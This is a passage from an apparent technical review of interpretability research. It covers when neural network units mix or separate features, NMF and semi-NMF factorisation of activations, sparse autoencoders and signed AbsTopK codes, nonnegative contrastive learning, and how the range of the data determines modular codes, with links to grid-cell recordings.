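Zhou and Klindt prove that if the class probabilities depend on more directions than there are units, the best encoder is generically nonlinear, meaning that exceptions require special coincidences. A linear encoder with too few units must discard some direction, so its predictions stay the same when the factors change along that direction, even though the true probabilities differ. The proof shows that some small local change to the encoder can improve any such network unless its readout gives every class the same probability for every input. Another linear network would do better than one with that readout, so the best encoder cannot be linear.

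To test this, Zhou and Klindt fixed the number of relevant directions at eight and varied the number of units from two to ten. They compared a linear encoder with one that had three hidden ReLU layers, using three distributions of factors and ten seeds each. With two, four or six units, the nonlinear encoder always predicted the class probabilities more accurately. With eight or ten, both encoders' predictions were almost exact. Neither encoder applied a ReLU to the units being counted, and the experiment measured predictions, not how many factors each unit followed. It therefore confirms the change at eight units but doesn't show how the nonlinear codes mix the factors.

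A layer with fewer units than factors can still have enough units for a linear code. In another experiment, 16 sparse factors affected the class probabilities through only eight combinations, so eight units were enough. Each unit mixed several factors, but a sparse decoder given the encoder's weights recovered all 16 almost perfectly. An ordinary linear decoder explained only about half the variance. When the sparse decoder learned the directions from the activities alone, its MCC was about 0.86 with one factor present at a time, and lower with two or three. Zhou and Klindt offer this as an explanation for the success of sparse autoencoders.

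### Measurements in large networks

The features of a large network are usually unknown, as Shi and colleagues point out, so researchers cannot calculate its share of single-feature units directly and use indirect measures instead. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30 per cent of units in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, that responded most strongly to positive film reviews with the 30 per cent that responded most strongly to negative ones. The two groups had more than 60 per cent of their units in common. This is weak evidence that units mix features, because positive and negative reviews share much of their vocabulary and subject matter, and a unit that follows one shared feature would appear in both groups.

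Words with several meanings can also make a unit seem to follow two concepts. A unit that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may just be responding to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier measurements of mixing overlooked this possibility, so they may have counted too many units as mixed.

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) took the inputs that most activated each unit in an image network and calculated how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. If these contributions fell into distinct groups, they split the unit into subunits whose activities add up exactly to the original unit's activity. One unit in the last layer of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, responded to several unrelated kinds of image, while its subunits responded more consistently. Mixed responses can therefore arise when separate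 groups of earlier units feed into the same unit.

Zhou and Klindt asked whether units that seem to follow a single concept also occur in other networks. In all twelve ordered pairs of four image networks, units with more consistent responses tended to have a closer match in the other network. The pattern was weaker in language models. In recordings from two monkeys, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant.

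In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that unit axes matter in a large language model. They looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form for a singular or plural subject when all other units are fixed at their average activity. About 200 units were enough for nearly perfect results, similar to the number of sparse-autoencoder features needed. The task required about 100 times as many components when they were chosen from the same layers' outputs, after a weight matrix has mixed the unit activities. Arora and colleagues attribute this difference to the privileged axes. But a unit that matters for verb forms may respond to something else in other texts, so a small set does not show that each unit follows one feature. Llama's unit activities can also be negative, so its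 axes are privileged without a nonnegativity constraint.

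## Nonnegative factorisation as a way to read and train deep networks, 2018 to 2026

If a trained network's neurons mix features, researchers can record the neurons' activities and factorise them into new units that are easier to interpret. A ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, so NMF applies to its activities as it does to photographs or word counts. Language models usually have signed activities, which require semi-NMF or its close relative, the sparse autoencoder. Researchers have also built nonnegative factorisation into training.

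### Components in image networks

Olah and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, applied NMF to the image classifier GoogLeNet. Each channel in the network runs one learned detector at every position in the image. For a single image, a layer's activities form a matrix X with one row per channel and one column per position. NMF approximates this matrix as X ≈ WH, where each column of W is a group of channels that tend to be active together, and the matching row of H shows where the group is active.

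GoogLeNet, for example, has several channels for floppy ears of slightly different shapes, and NMF can gather such channels into one group. A user can then look at a few groups instead of tens of thousands of activities. Olah and colleagues wrote that, in their experience with the method, the groups represented the activities less efficiently than groups found without the nonnegativity constraint, but seemed more independent and meaningful. The groups describe only one image, so each new image needs its own factorisation.

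Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, looked for components that recur across images. They took all the images that a classifier had assigned to one class, rightly or wrongly, and cut random crops from them. They averaged each channel's activity over each crop and factorised the resulting channel-by-crop matrix with ordinary NMF. Because of the averaging, grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as the same thing. For the class "chain saw", the components seemed to correspond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

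Such components can help explain mistakes. The classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, and the two most influential components were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. To split a hard-to-interpret component into narrower ones, the user can take the 10% of crops in which it is most active and factorise their activities at an earlier layer.

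Fel and colleagues tested whether the components are useful by showing people images with the classifier's decisions and an explanation of each, then asking them to predict its decisions on new images. The table gives their accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations. Heat maps mark the pixels that influenced a decision, and ACE is an older method that groups image segments into clusters.

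| Task | Best heat map | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Types of leaf | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The components helped people a lot in the first task and a little in the second, but in the third, people did worse with them than with no explanation. ACE puts each segment in exactly one cluster, much like vector quantisation, so its lower scores fit the idea that adding several components together matters. But ACE divides the images differently, which may explain some of the gap.

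In another test, people saw five crops and had to find the one that came from a different component. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70 per cent of the time and other people 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Neither test included components from PCA or ICA, so the results show that people can understand and use NMF components, but not that nonnegativity is the reason.

To check whether the components matter to the classifier, Fel and colleagues also multiplied each component's activity by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measured how much of the resulting variation in the output each component caused. Removing components in the order ranked by this measure changed the classifier's output faster than removing them in the order given by an older, gradient-based score. The same was true for components from PCA and ICA, so this test supports the ranking method rather than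 the choice of NMF.

### Sparse autoencoders as nonnegative codes

Plain NMF does not work for most language models because their activities can be negative. Each layer of a transformer, the usual architecture for these models, adds its output to a list of numbers called the residual stream, which can take either sign. Many recent models also multiply each neuron's activity by a second signal, called a gate, which can make the product negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that preprocessing the activities to remove negative values may distort their structure. Most researchers who factorise such activities therefore use semi-NMF, which lets the weights have either sign. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) adds a sparsity penalty on the code, since an input should contain only a few concepts.

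This version of semi-NMF has the same objective as a sparse autoencoder with ReLU units, apart from a constant that autoencoders usually add to the reconstruction:

| Method | Minimise | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF with a sparsity cost | ‖X − WH‖² + λ ΣH | any H ≥ 0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | ‖X − WH‖² + λ ΣH | H = max(0, EX + b) |

ΣH is the sum of all the activities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both methods need a limit on the length of W's columns, so that rescaling cannot lower the penalty.

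Semi-NMF searches for the best nonnegative code for each input. A sparse autoencoder learns an encoder, with weights E and biases b, that computes the code in one step. With W fixed, the autoencoder cannot reach a lower loss than semi-NMF, because semi-NMF could choose the same code. But the encoder needs little computation for each new input, so training on billions of words is practical.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive this encoder from the search it replaces. Leaving out biases, the argument runs as follows:

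1. Start with every activity at zero and take one gradient step, of size 1, to reduce half the squared error. Each unit moves to u, the inner product of its weight pattern with the input.
2. Choose the nonnegative activity h that minimises ½(h − u)² + λh. The answer is max(0, u − λ), a ReLU with a threshold.
3. Replace the weights and thresholds in this formula with learned ones, to make up for stopping after a single step.

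Other sparsity penalties give other common types of sparse autoencoder. A fixed penalty of λ for every active unit gives the JumpReLU, which keeps u unchanged if it is at least √(2λ) and otherwise outputs zero. A limit of k active units gives TopK, which keeps the k largest values. If λ is 0.5 and u is 2, the ReLU outputs 1.5 and the JumpReLU outputs 2, so only the ReLU underestimates strong activities. All three derivations require h to be nonnegative.

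Stopping after one step can be costly. On artificial data, Nelson and colleagues replaced a one-step encoder with one that takes five steps, and the reconstruction error fell from 0.318 to 0.001. (Both encoders allowed negative activities.)

Sparse autoencoders usually have more units than the layer has dimensions, because a layer may store many features in few neurons through superposition. The main uniqueness theorems for NMF do not cover this case, since they require the number of units to equal the rank of the data. Bağcı and colleagues judge that both semi-NMF and ordinary sparse autoencoders give more coherent units than the original neurons, but that repeated runs give different units. Neither method preserves the network's outputs exactly.

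A ReLU encoder can also have units that never activate. If a unit's input is negative for all the data, the ReLU passes no gradient back, so training cannot make the unit active again. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in a transformer's MLP layers. When the autoencoder had twice as many units as the layer had neurons, sometimes fewer than half the units were active enough to interpret.

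### Semi-NMF on language models

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, went back to semi-NMF without a learned encoder. Their matrix X has a row for each neuron in one layer of a language model and a column for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a collection of text. Each column of W is a pattern of neurons that act together, and H records how strongly each pattern is active for each token. They made W sparse instead of H, keeping only the largest 1 per cent of the weights in each column and setting the rest to zero.

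W can have either sign, so they update it by ordinary least squares. To keep H nonnegative, they use a multiplicative rule from Ding and colleagues:

H ← H × √( ([WᵀX]₊ + [WᵀW]₋H) / ([WᵀX]₋ + [WᵀW]₊H) )

[M]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix M, and [M]₋ keeps the absolute values of its negative entries. Both have zeros elsewhere. The terms in the ratio, and the ratio itself, are therefore nonnegative. If W and X have no negative entries, the rule becomes Lee and Seung's update, except that it uses the square root of the ratio.

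Shafran and colleagues ran two tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In the first, a language model described the texts in which a component was most active, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the semi-NMF components matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. The components did about as well as, or better than, large public sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers' outputs.

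The second test measured steering. Shafran and colleagues amplified one component while the model continued the words "I think that", and another model scored the text for fluency and for how clearly it expressed the concept. Semi-NMF scored higher than the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activity for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about the concept. The effects were modest, with average combined scores between 0.10 and 0.45 across the Llama layers tested, on a scale from 0 to 2.

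The fairest comparison is with sparse autoencoders that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same text with the same number of units. Semi-NMF did better on both tests. But sparse autoencoders normally have thousands of units, and these had only 100 in the steering test, so the comparison may have favoured semi-NMF. Both methods use nonnegative codes, so the result is not evidence for or against nonnegativity. Shafran and colleagues left out PCA and ICA because both had done worse than sparse autoencoders in such tests in earlier studies.

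They also found that related components share neurons. In GPT-2 Large, the components for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons. Amplifying this core raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons that only the Monday component used raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the other six. The core neurons therefore mix the days, while the components built from them are more specific.

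Shafran and colleagues tested at most 400 components. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, systematic large-scale comparisons between semi-NMF and sparse autoencoders are still limited.

### A ReLU on the output of contrastive learning

In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed a network's training to make its output units easier to interpret, whereas factorising a network's activities leaves the network unchanged.

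Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. It makes altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it, and trains the network to give copies of the same image similar codes and copies of different images dissimilar ones. One version of the loss is

−2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

Here E is an average, f(x) is the code for a copy x, x⁺ is another copy of the same image, and x⁻ is a copy of a randomly chosen image. The loss depends only on inner products between codes, so it has the rotation problem, in which every rotation of an optimal code is also optimal. Wang and colleagues note that the same holds for any unconstrained loss that depends only on inner products or distances between codes.

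Minimising this loss is equivalent to factorising a matrix, as HaoChen and colleagues showed in 2021:

1. Let P(x, x′) be the probability that training pairs x with x′ as copies of the same image, and let P(x) be the probability of x. Build a matrix A with entries P(x, x′)/√(P(x)P(x′)).
2. Let F be a matrix with one row for each copy, equal to √P(x) f(x).
3. Expand ‖A − FFᵀ‖². The product of A and FFᵀ gives the first term of the loss, and the square of FFᵀ gives the second. What remains does not depend on the network.

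The entries of A come from probabilities, so they are nonnegative. If the network ends in a ReLU, the entries of F are nonnegative too, and the problem becomes symmetric NMF, which uses the same nonnegative matrix for both factors. Pehlevan and colleagues' similarity matching has the same form, with inner products of whitened data in place of A.

For example, suppose there are two equally common classes of image, and training pairs each image with a random one from its own class. Encoding one class as (√2, 0) and the other as (0, √2) is optimal. Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which have the same inner products and therefore the same loss. The ReLU rules out the rotated code because it contains a negative entry.

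Wang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, up to the order of the units, under two main assumptions. Training must draw the two images in each pair independently from the same hidden class, and every class must have at least one image that belongs to no other class, which is again the separability condition. The unit for class c then has the activity P(c|x)/√P(c), so it is active only for images that could belong to that class.

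The theorem does not guarantee that the classes are meaningful. Wang and colleagues suggest that a hidden class might be a specific type of car, and in the extreme case every original image is its own class. If the classes were combinations such as "red car" and "blue car", each unit would respond to one class but mix colour with object type.

They tested the idea on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They measured disentanglement with SEPIN, the information about the input that one unit carries and the other units don't. SEPIN values here are multiplied by 100. The measure doesn't use the true factors, so it can't show whether each unit follows only one of them.

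| Measure | Ordinary loss | With a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| SEPIN, top unit | 0.88 | 7.43 |
| SEPIN, top 100 units | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| SEPIN, all units | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier, all 2,048 units (%) | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| The same, 512 units with the highest average activity (%) | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| The same, 512 random units (%) | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | 77.3 | 79.2 |

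SEPIN rose greatly for the top units but hardly at all on average across all units. Similarly, with the ReLU, only the most active quarter of the units carried all the information the classifier needed. A random quarter did worse than it did without the ReLU, where the information was spread over all the units.

About 90 per cent of the activations for each image were zero with the ReLU, and almost none were without it. The gains in accuracy were smaller on other data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the accuracy of a linear classifier rose only from 87.6 to 87.8 per cent. Some units were inactive for every image, 86 out of 512 in one example. Letting a small gradient through for negative inputs helped on CIFAR-10, but the plain ReLU worked better on ImageNet-100.

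### The dispute over signed features

Zhu and colleagues argue that nonnegative codes are a poor match for language models because many concepts have two opposite directions, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. A signed unit can represent both directions with a single weight pattern, whereas a nonnegative code needs an ON-OFF pair with opposite patterns, or it cannot represent one of the directions.

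Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k activities with the largest absolute values. In one example, they compared sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", and a single unit was positive for one word and negative for the other. They then trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on four language models. AbsTopK usually reconstructed the activities more accurately, and it scored best in 40 of 48 comparisons across six tasks at two layers of each model.

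AbsTopK's advantage was most consistent in two tasks that delete units, where it came first at every layer. The first task trains a classifier on data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, then tests whether deleting the units for gender makes the classifier rely on profession instead. The second tests whether the units for one concept can be deleted without harming classifiers for other concepts.

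The autoencoders in these comparisons all had the same number of units. Since a signed unit can replace two nonnegative ones, AbsTopK had up to twice as many directions available. Comparing it with a nonnegative autoencoder that has twice as many units would better test whether the signs themselves help.

Nelson and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, and found a different pattern:

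| Measure | TopK (nonnegative) | AbsTopK (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, Pythia | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| Reconstruction error, DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Similarity of weight patterns between runs, Pythia | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| Similarity of weight patterns between runs, DINOv2 | 0.836 | 0.862 |
| Overlap of active units between runs, Pythia | 0.398 | 0.631 |
| Score for removing gender and similar biases, Pythia | 0.381 | 0.330 |
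| Score for leaving other concepts unharmed, Pythia | 0.043 | 0.031 |

The signed code was more reproducible, but it reconstructed the activities less accurately and did worse in both deletion tasks. Nelson and colleagues suggest that their reconstruction results differ from those of Zhu and colleagues because the training differed. On artificial data they generated from signed codes, AbsTopK did reduce the error, from 0.447 to 0.318. AbsTopK may therefore help only when the features are two-sided, and many features of real networks may just be present or absent.

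Nelson and colleagues also point out that the task of removing biases may favour nonnegative codes. Deleting a unit means setting its activity to zero. In a nonnegative code, zero clearly means that the concept is absent, but in a signed code it is the midpoint between two opposites.

Networks can also place unrelated features in opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did when the features rarely occurred together. A signed autoencoder could represent two such features with a single mixed unit, positive for one and negative for the other, whereas a nonnegative autoencoder could give each feature its own unit.

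## How the range of the data decides between separate and mixed units, 2024 to 2026

The theorems of Whittington and colleagues apply to independent factors, but the factors behind real data are often correlated. Taller people, for example, are usually heavier. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues worked out when a nonnegative, low-energy code still gives such factors separate units in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024). The result depends mostly on whether the factors can reach their extremes in every combination, whatever their correlation. They call this property range independence. Height and weight have it if the tallest people include some of the heaviest and some of the lightest, and the shortest people do too, even if some of these combinations are rare.

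### When mixing saves energy

The network in their proof is a linear autoencoder whose inputs are the factors. Its code is a linear function of the factors plus a bias. No activity may be negative, and a linear readout must reconstruct every factor exactly. The best code minimises the energy term plus λ times the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose a unit carries w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are two factors shifted to have mean 0. We could replace it with two units, one carrying w₁s₁ and the other w₂s₂. The energy of each unit is its variance plus its squared bias, and the cheapest bias just lifts the unit's lowest value to zero. The mixed unit needs one bias instead of two, and its variance contains an extra term, 2w₁w₂ times the covariance of the factors. For any number of factors, the mixed unit uses more energy than the separate ones if

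(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ wⱼ²(min sⱼ)²

Here w·s is the weighted sum of the factors, each minimum is the lowest value in the dataset, and ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ is a covariance. If a factor's lowest value is further from its mean than its highest value is, we first reverse the factor's sign, because a separate unit would use less energy to encode the reversed factor.

Dorrell and colleagues proved that the best codes contain only separate units exactly when this inequality holds for every w that mixes two or more factors. If it fails for some w, adding a very weak unit with those weights to a code of separate units lowers the loss. The strength λ does not appear in the inequality because the penalty on weights never favours mixing in this network. For factors encoded with given strengths, the readout weights are smallest when the factors lie in perpendicular directions in the code, as they do with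 separate units.

For example, take two uncorrelated factors with mean 0, minimum −1 and maximum 1, and a unit with equal weights, w = (1, 1). The covariance term is zero, so only the squared biases matter. They depend on the shape that the data fill when we plot one factor against the other:

| Shape of the data | Lowest value of s₁ + s₂ | Squared bias, mixed unit | Squared biases, separate units | Cheaper |
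|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with corners at (±1, ±1) | −2 | 4 | 2 | separate |
| Disc of radius 1 | −1.41 | 2 | 2 | neither |
| Diamond with corners at ±1 on the axes | −1 | 1 | 2 | mixed |

In the diamond, one factor must be 0 whenever the other is at an extreme. The two factors therefore never lower a mixed unit to −2, so a smaller bias is enough. All three shapes have zero correlation, so correlation alone cannot determine whether the units separate.

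Strongly correlated factors can still have separate units. Suppose the data contain only the four corners of the square, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each occurring 47.5 per cent of the time and the other two corners 2.5 per cent each. The correlation is 0.9. The strongest candidate for a mixed unit is the difference, s₁ − s₂, which has a low variance because the factors usually agree. But the difference is −2 at the rare point (−1, 1). The left side of the inequality is 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 and the right side is 2, so separate units still use less energy. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the left side is still larger, at 2.02.

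### An ellipse inside the data

The inequality also has a geometric form. Let F be the matrix with (min sⱼ)² on its diagonal and minus the covariances everywhere else. The condition becomes

(min w·s)² > wᵀFw for every w that mixes factors

If F is positive definite, the equation yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 describes an ellipse, or an ellipsoid when there are three or more factors. For a direction w of length 1, the ellipse reaches a distance of √(wᵀFw) from the centre. The data must reach further than this in every mixed direction. This means the convex hull of the data (the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points) must enclose the ellipse.

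For the uncorrelated factors in the table, F is the identity matrix and the ellipse is the unit circle. The square encloses this circle, but the diamond does not, because its sides pass within 0.71 of the centre.

Correlation changes the shape of the ellipse but not its extent along each axis, so it always fits inside a rectangle that spans the factors' ranges. With a correlation of 0.9 between the four corners, the ellipse stretches towards the two rare corners and reaches a distance of 1.38, just short of the corners at 1.41.

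The data do not have to fill the corners completely. If two factors are spread evenly over the square, mixing them saves energy only once the triangle missing from a corner reaches just under 7 per cent of the area.

Checking factors in pairs is not enough when there are three or more, although the corollary in which Dorrell and colleagues define range independence compares only pairs. Consider three factors that take just four equally common combinations: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Any two factors are independent and take all four pairs of extreme values, but all three are never −1 at once. The mixed unit s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + 1 has activities 4, 0, 0 and 0 and an energy of 4, whereas three separate units have a total energy of 6. The full inequality correctly favours mixing. The safe rule, which Dorrell and colleagues also give in words, is that the data should include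 every corner of the whole range.

### Cutting corners and adding correlation

Dorrell and colleagues first tested the inequality on linear autoencoders. They built a dataset that just satisfied it, and removing a single point turned separate units into mixed ones. They then generated many datasets and measured the largest angle between any unit's weights and the nearest factor axis. The inequality correctly predicted which datasets would give an angle of zero. When a dataset violated it, the size of the violation roughly tracked how mixed the units were. A measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not predict the result.

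The next experiments tested for the same pattern in nonlinear networks, which the proof does not cover. They altered the training data in three ways: cutting off corners, removing points elsewhere, and adding correlation while keeping the corners. If the range matters more than statistical dependence, cutting off corners should cause the most mixing even when all three changes make the factors equally dependent.

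When factors such as height and weight are correlated, a unit that tracks height also carries some information about weight, which complicates the scoring. Dorrell and colleagues therefore adapted the InfoM score to measure how much each unit reveals about one factor when all the others are already known.

In the first task, a network saw a 9-by-9-pixel image with one pixel lit. It had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"), each as a number from 1 to 9. The network had 25 hidden ReLU units, with penalties on squared activities and weights. When the data included all 81 combinations, each hidden unit encoded either "what" or "where". Without the constraints, the units mixed the two.

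Plotting "what" against "where" gives a square of 81 points, and changes to this square had different effects:

- Removing one point from a corner left the units separate, but removing more from that corner made some units mixed.
- Removing points along the diagonals, starting in the middle, did not make units mixed, even after it had taken the outermost point from all four corners.
- Duplicating points on a diagonal, which adds correlation, caused less mixing than cutting corners did at the same level of dependence.

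The linear inequality predicts that units should stay separate even without the three points nearest a corner, so these ReLU networks seem to mix somewhat sooner than the linear theory predicts. The overall pattern still supports the theory, and it also appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder that compressed three factors into six nonnegative units.

The test on images used 12,288 pictures from Isaac3D that varied in six factors. Removing data from the corners of the range again reduced separation more than adding correlation or removing central data. The network was the quantised autoencoder of Hsu and colleagues, which has no nonnegativity constraint, so the test does not measure how much nonnegativity helps on images. The result suggests that the range of the data matters for other disentangling methods too.

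### When one wave is a multiple of another

Signals that change over time also have a joint range. Dorrell and colleagues studied linear recurrent networks that had to produce two cosine waves of different frequencies from nonnegative activities. Whether the waves got separate units depended on the ratio of their frequencies.

If the fast wave's frequency is an integer multiple of the slow wave's, the fast wave is at the same point in its cycle every time the slow wave reaches its trough. A mixed unit can therefore align the fast wave's peak with that trough, which raises the unit's lowest value. For example, cos t + ¼ cos 2t never falls below −0.75, so its squared bias is 0.56. Separate units for cos t and ¼ cos 2t need squared biases of 1 and 0.06, or 1.06 in total. Because the waves are uncorrelated, the total variance is the same either way, so mixing uses less energy.

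This does not work when the ratio is 3 to 2. The fast wave completes one and a half cycles between one trough of the slow wave and the next. If the fast wave is at its peak at one trough, it is at its lowest point at the next, so a mixed unit needs the full bias. If the ratio is irrational, the two waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, so their range is a complete rectangle.

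Dorrell and colleagues proved that a network mixes two waves in the same units when the ratio of their frequencies is an integer and separates them when it is irrational, provided that the penalty on the recurrent weights is large and the network runs indefinitely. For non-integer fractions, they proved separation only for waves that start in phase and relied on simulations for the rest. A network that runs for a limited time may also mix waves whose frequency ratio is only close to an integer.

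The same pattern appeared in recurrent ReLU networks that received pulses at two frequencies and had to produce waves at the sum and difference of those frequencies. The ratio of the two output frequencies determined whether the units were mixed.

In a final test, a randomly initialised network with two tanh units generated sequences of outputs, and a larger ReLU network learned to reproduce them. Dorrell and colleagues chose the inputs to control which pairs of activities occurred in the first network. When the two activities were correlated but still reached every corner of their joint range, the ReLU network kept separate units for them. Removing corners led to mixed units, and making the corners rarer had the same effect more slowly.

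### The puzzle of grid cells and rewards

Range independence may explain the difference between two 2019 studies that recorded from the entorhinal cortex, the region that contains grid cells. Dorrell and colleagues describe the findings as seemingly in conflict. William Butler and colleagues found that rewarded locations rotated the grid patterns, but the cells still represented only the animal's position. Charlotte Boccara and colleagues found that the patterns warped towards the rewards, so the activity of individual cells depended on both position and reward.

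Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward positions fixed for a whole day, so some combinations of the animal's position and its displacement from a reward could never occur. Butler and colleagues alternated between rewarding specific locations and letting the animals search for randomly scattered rewards, so every combination was possible.

Whittington and colleagues had already suggested that the placement of rewards caused the difference. But their theorem requires the variables to be independent, and position and reward were correlated in both experiments, so only the difference in range distinguishes the two cases.

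Dorrell and colleagues tested this explanation with linear recurrent networks that moved around rooms of 3 by 3 locations. At the start of each trial, the network received the reward's position. After that it received only its own movements, and had to output its position and its displacement from the reward. In some rooms the reward was in one of two fixed places, and in others it could be anywhere.

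The networks had separate units for position and reward as long as some rooms had random rewards, and mixed units only when every room had fixed rewards. The same theory thus accounts for both recordings, but only after the fact, and Dorrell and colleagues acknowledge that it needs experimental tests. One test would be to add occasional random rewards to an experiment like Boccara and colleagues' and see whether the grid cells go back to representing position alone.

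The random rewards could be rarer if the animal tolerated less error. The theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, so a combination that occurs once in a million trials counts as much as a common one. Dorrell and colleagues illustrate the problem with data at the four corners of a square, one of which occurs only 1 per cent of the time. The units separate when the penalty on reconstruction errors is high, but with a lower penalty the best network reconstructs the rare corner badly and mixes the factors, which uses less energy.

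### Units that only look mixed

If correlated factors can have separate units, researchers who do not measure every factor may mistake a pure unit for a mixed one. Dorrell and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that tracked its displacement from three objects. In 80 per cent of rooms the objects' positions were random, and in the rest they lay along a diagonal line. Their positions were therefore correlated but range-independent, and each unit in the trained network followed one object.

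They then analysed the network as if they knew about only two objects. Because of the correlation, units that followed the third object carried information about the other two and so appeared mixed. The conditional score avoids this error only if the researcher can include the missing factor.

Dorrell and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the mixed tuning to position, heading and speed that Hardcastle and colleagues reported in 2017. They do not think it explains all mixed cells. For example, cells that respond to both position and velocity appear to help update the grid pattern as the animal moves.

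Recordings from the hippocampus support the view that some mixing is real. *INTENSE* (2026) analysed neurons in CA1, a region of the mouse hippocampus, and corrected for correlations between the recorded behaviours. After the correction, 11.2 per cent of the neurons that responded to any variable still responded to two or more, usually position and body direction. If every neuron followed only one variable, errors in the correction would have made only about 4.5 per cent appear to respond to two or more. However, the correction can't remove the influence of unrecorded variables.

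Even when units are mixed, a network's computations may be separable. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on tasks from the study by Yang and colleagues. They tested whether removing one part of the activity impaired one task but spared another, and removing a different part did the reverse. In tanh networks, removing individual units scored 0.00 on their measure of this, while removing directions in a rotated code scored 0.37. This supports Driscoll and colleagues' view that tanh networks have clusters that do not line up with units. In networks with softplus, whose activities are always positive, removing individual units scored 0.59 without any rotation.

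### Factors that push the data in similar directions

Dorrell and colleagues analysed an autoencoder whose inputs are the factors themselves. A network more often receives mixtures of the factors, x = As, where column j of A gives the direction in which factor j moves the data. *Convex Efficient Coding* extends the theorem to any A with linearly independent columns.

If two columns are not perpendicular, the penalty on weights can favour mixing, as Whittington and colleagues had argued informally. To include this effect, let G = AᵀA, which contains the overlaps between the columns, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the factors. The matrix that defines the ellipse becomes

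F = λDGD − λG⁻¹ − Σ

where D is a diagonal matrix with

Dⱼⱼ² = [⟨sⱼ²⟩ + (min sⱼ)² + λ(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ] / (λGⱼⱼ)

The diagonal entries of F are still (min sⱼ)², so the ellipse reaches as far along each axis as before, but the overlap changes its tilt. If both factors move the data in similar directions, the ellipse stretches towards the corners where both factors are high or both are low. If the columns of A are perpendicular and have length 1, the overlap has no effect and F is the same matrix as in Dorrell and colleagues' theorem.

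We can calculate how much overlap the code tolerates for two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1. Let the columns of A have length 1, with an angle θ between them. The off-diagonal entry of F is then

cos θ × (4/3 + 2λ/sin²θ)

The square encloses the ellipse only if this number is below 1 in absolute value. The smallest angle at which the units stay separate therefore depends on λ:

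| Weight penalty λ | Smallest angle between the factors' directions |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 41 degrees |
| 0.1 | 53 degrees |
| 1 | 73 degrees |

The first row shows that a small penalty on weights is not always enough to separate factors, even independent factors with a perfectly rectangular range. Whittington and colleagues had expected it to be enough. When this penalty is small, the network shrinks its activities and enlarges its readout weights until the activity and weight penalties are again comparable, so the reduction in penalty from mixing never becomes negligible.

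Overlap between the columns can also turn mixed units into separate ones. Suppose two factors never take opposite extremes, so that two corners of the square are empty. With perpendicular columns, a unit that carries the difference of the factors may be worthwhile because it needs only a small bias. The right amount of overlap tilts the ellipse away from the empty corners, which can bring it inside the data. *Convex Efficient Coding* confirms both effects in simulations, where overlap makes the units mixed in one dataset and separate in another.

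### A condition that is both necessary and sufficient

Enclosing the ellipse does not guarantee separate units. The disc of radius 1 in the first table encloses the unit circle but touches it everywhere, and every rotation of the code has the same energy. *Convex Efficient Coding* therefore also requires that the boundaries of the hull and the ellipse touch only at points where a single factor reaches its maximum or minimum on the ellipse. Together, the two requirements form the tight scattering condition.

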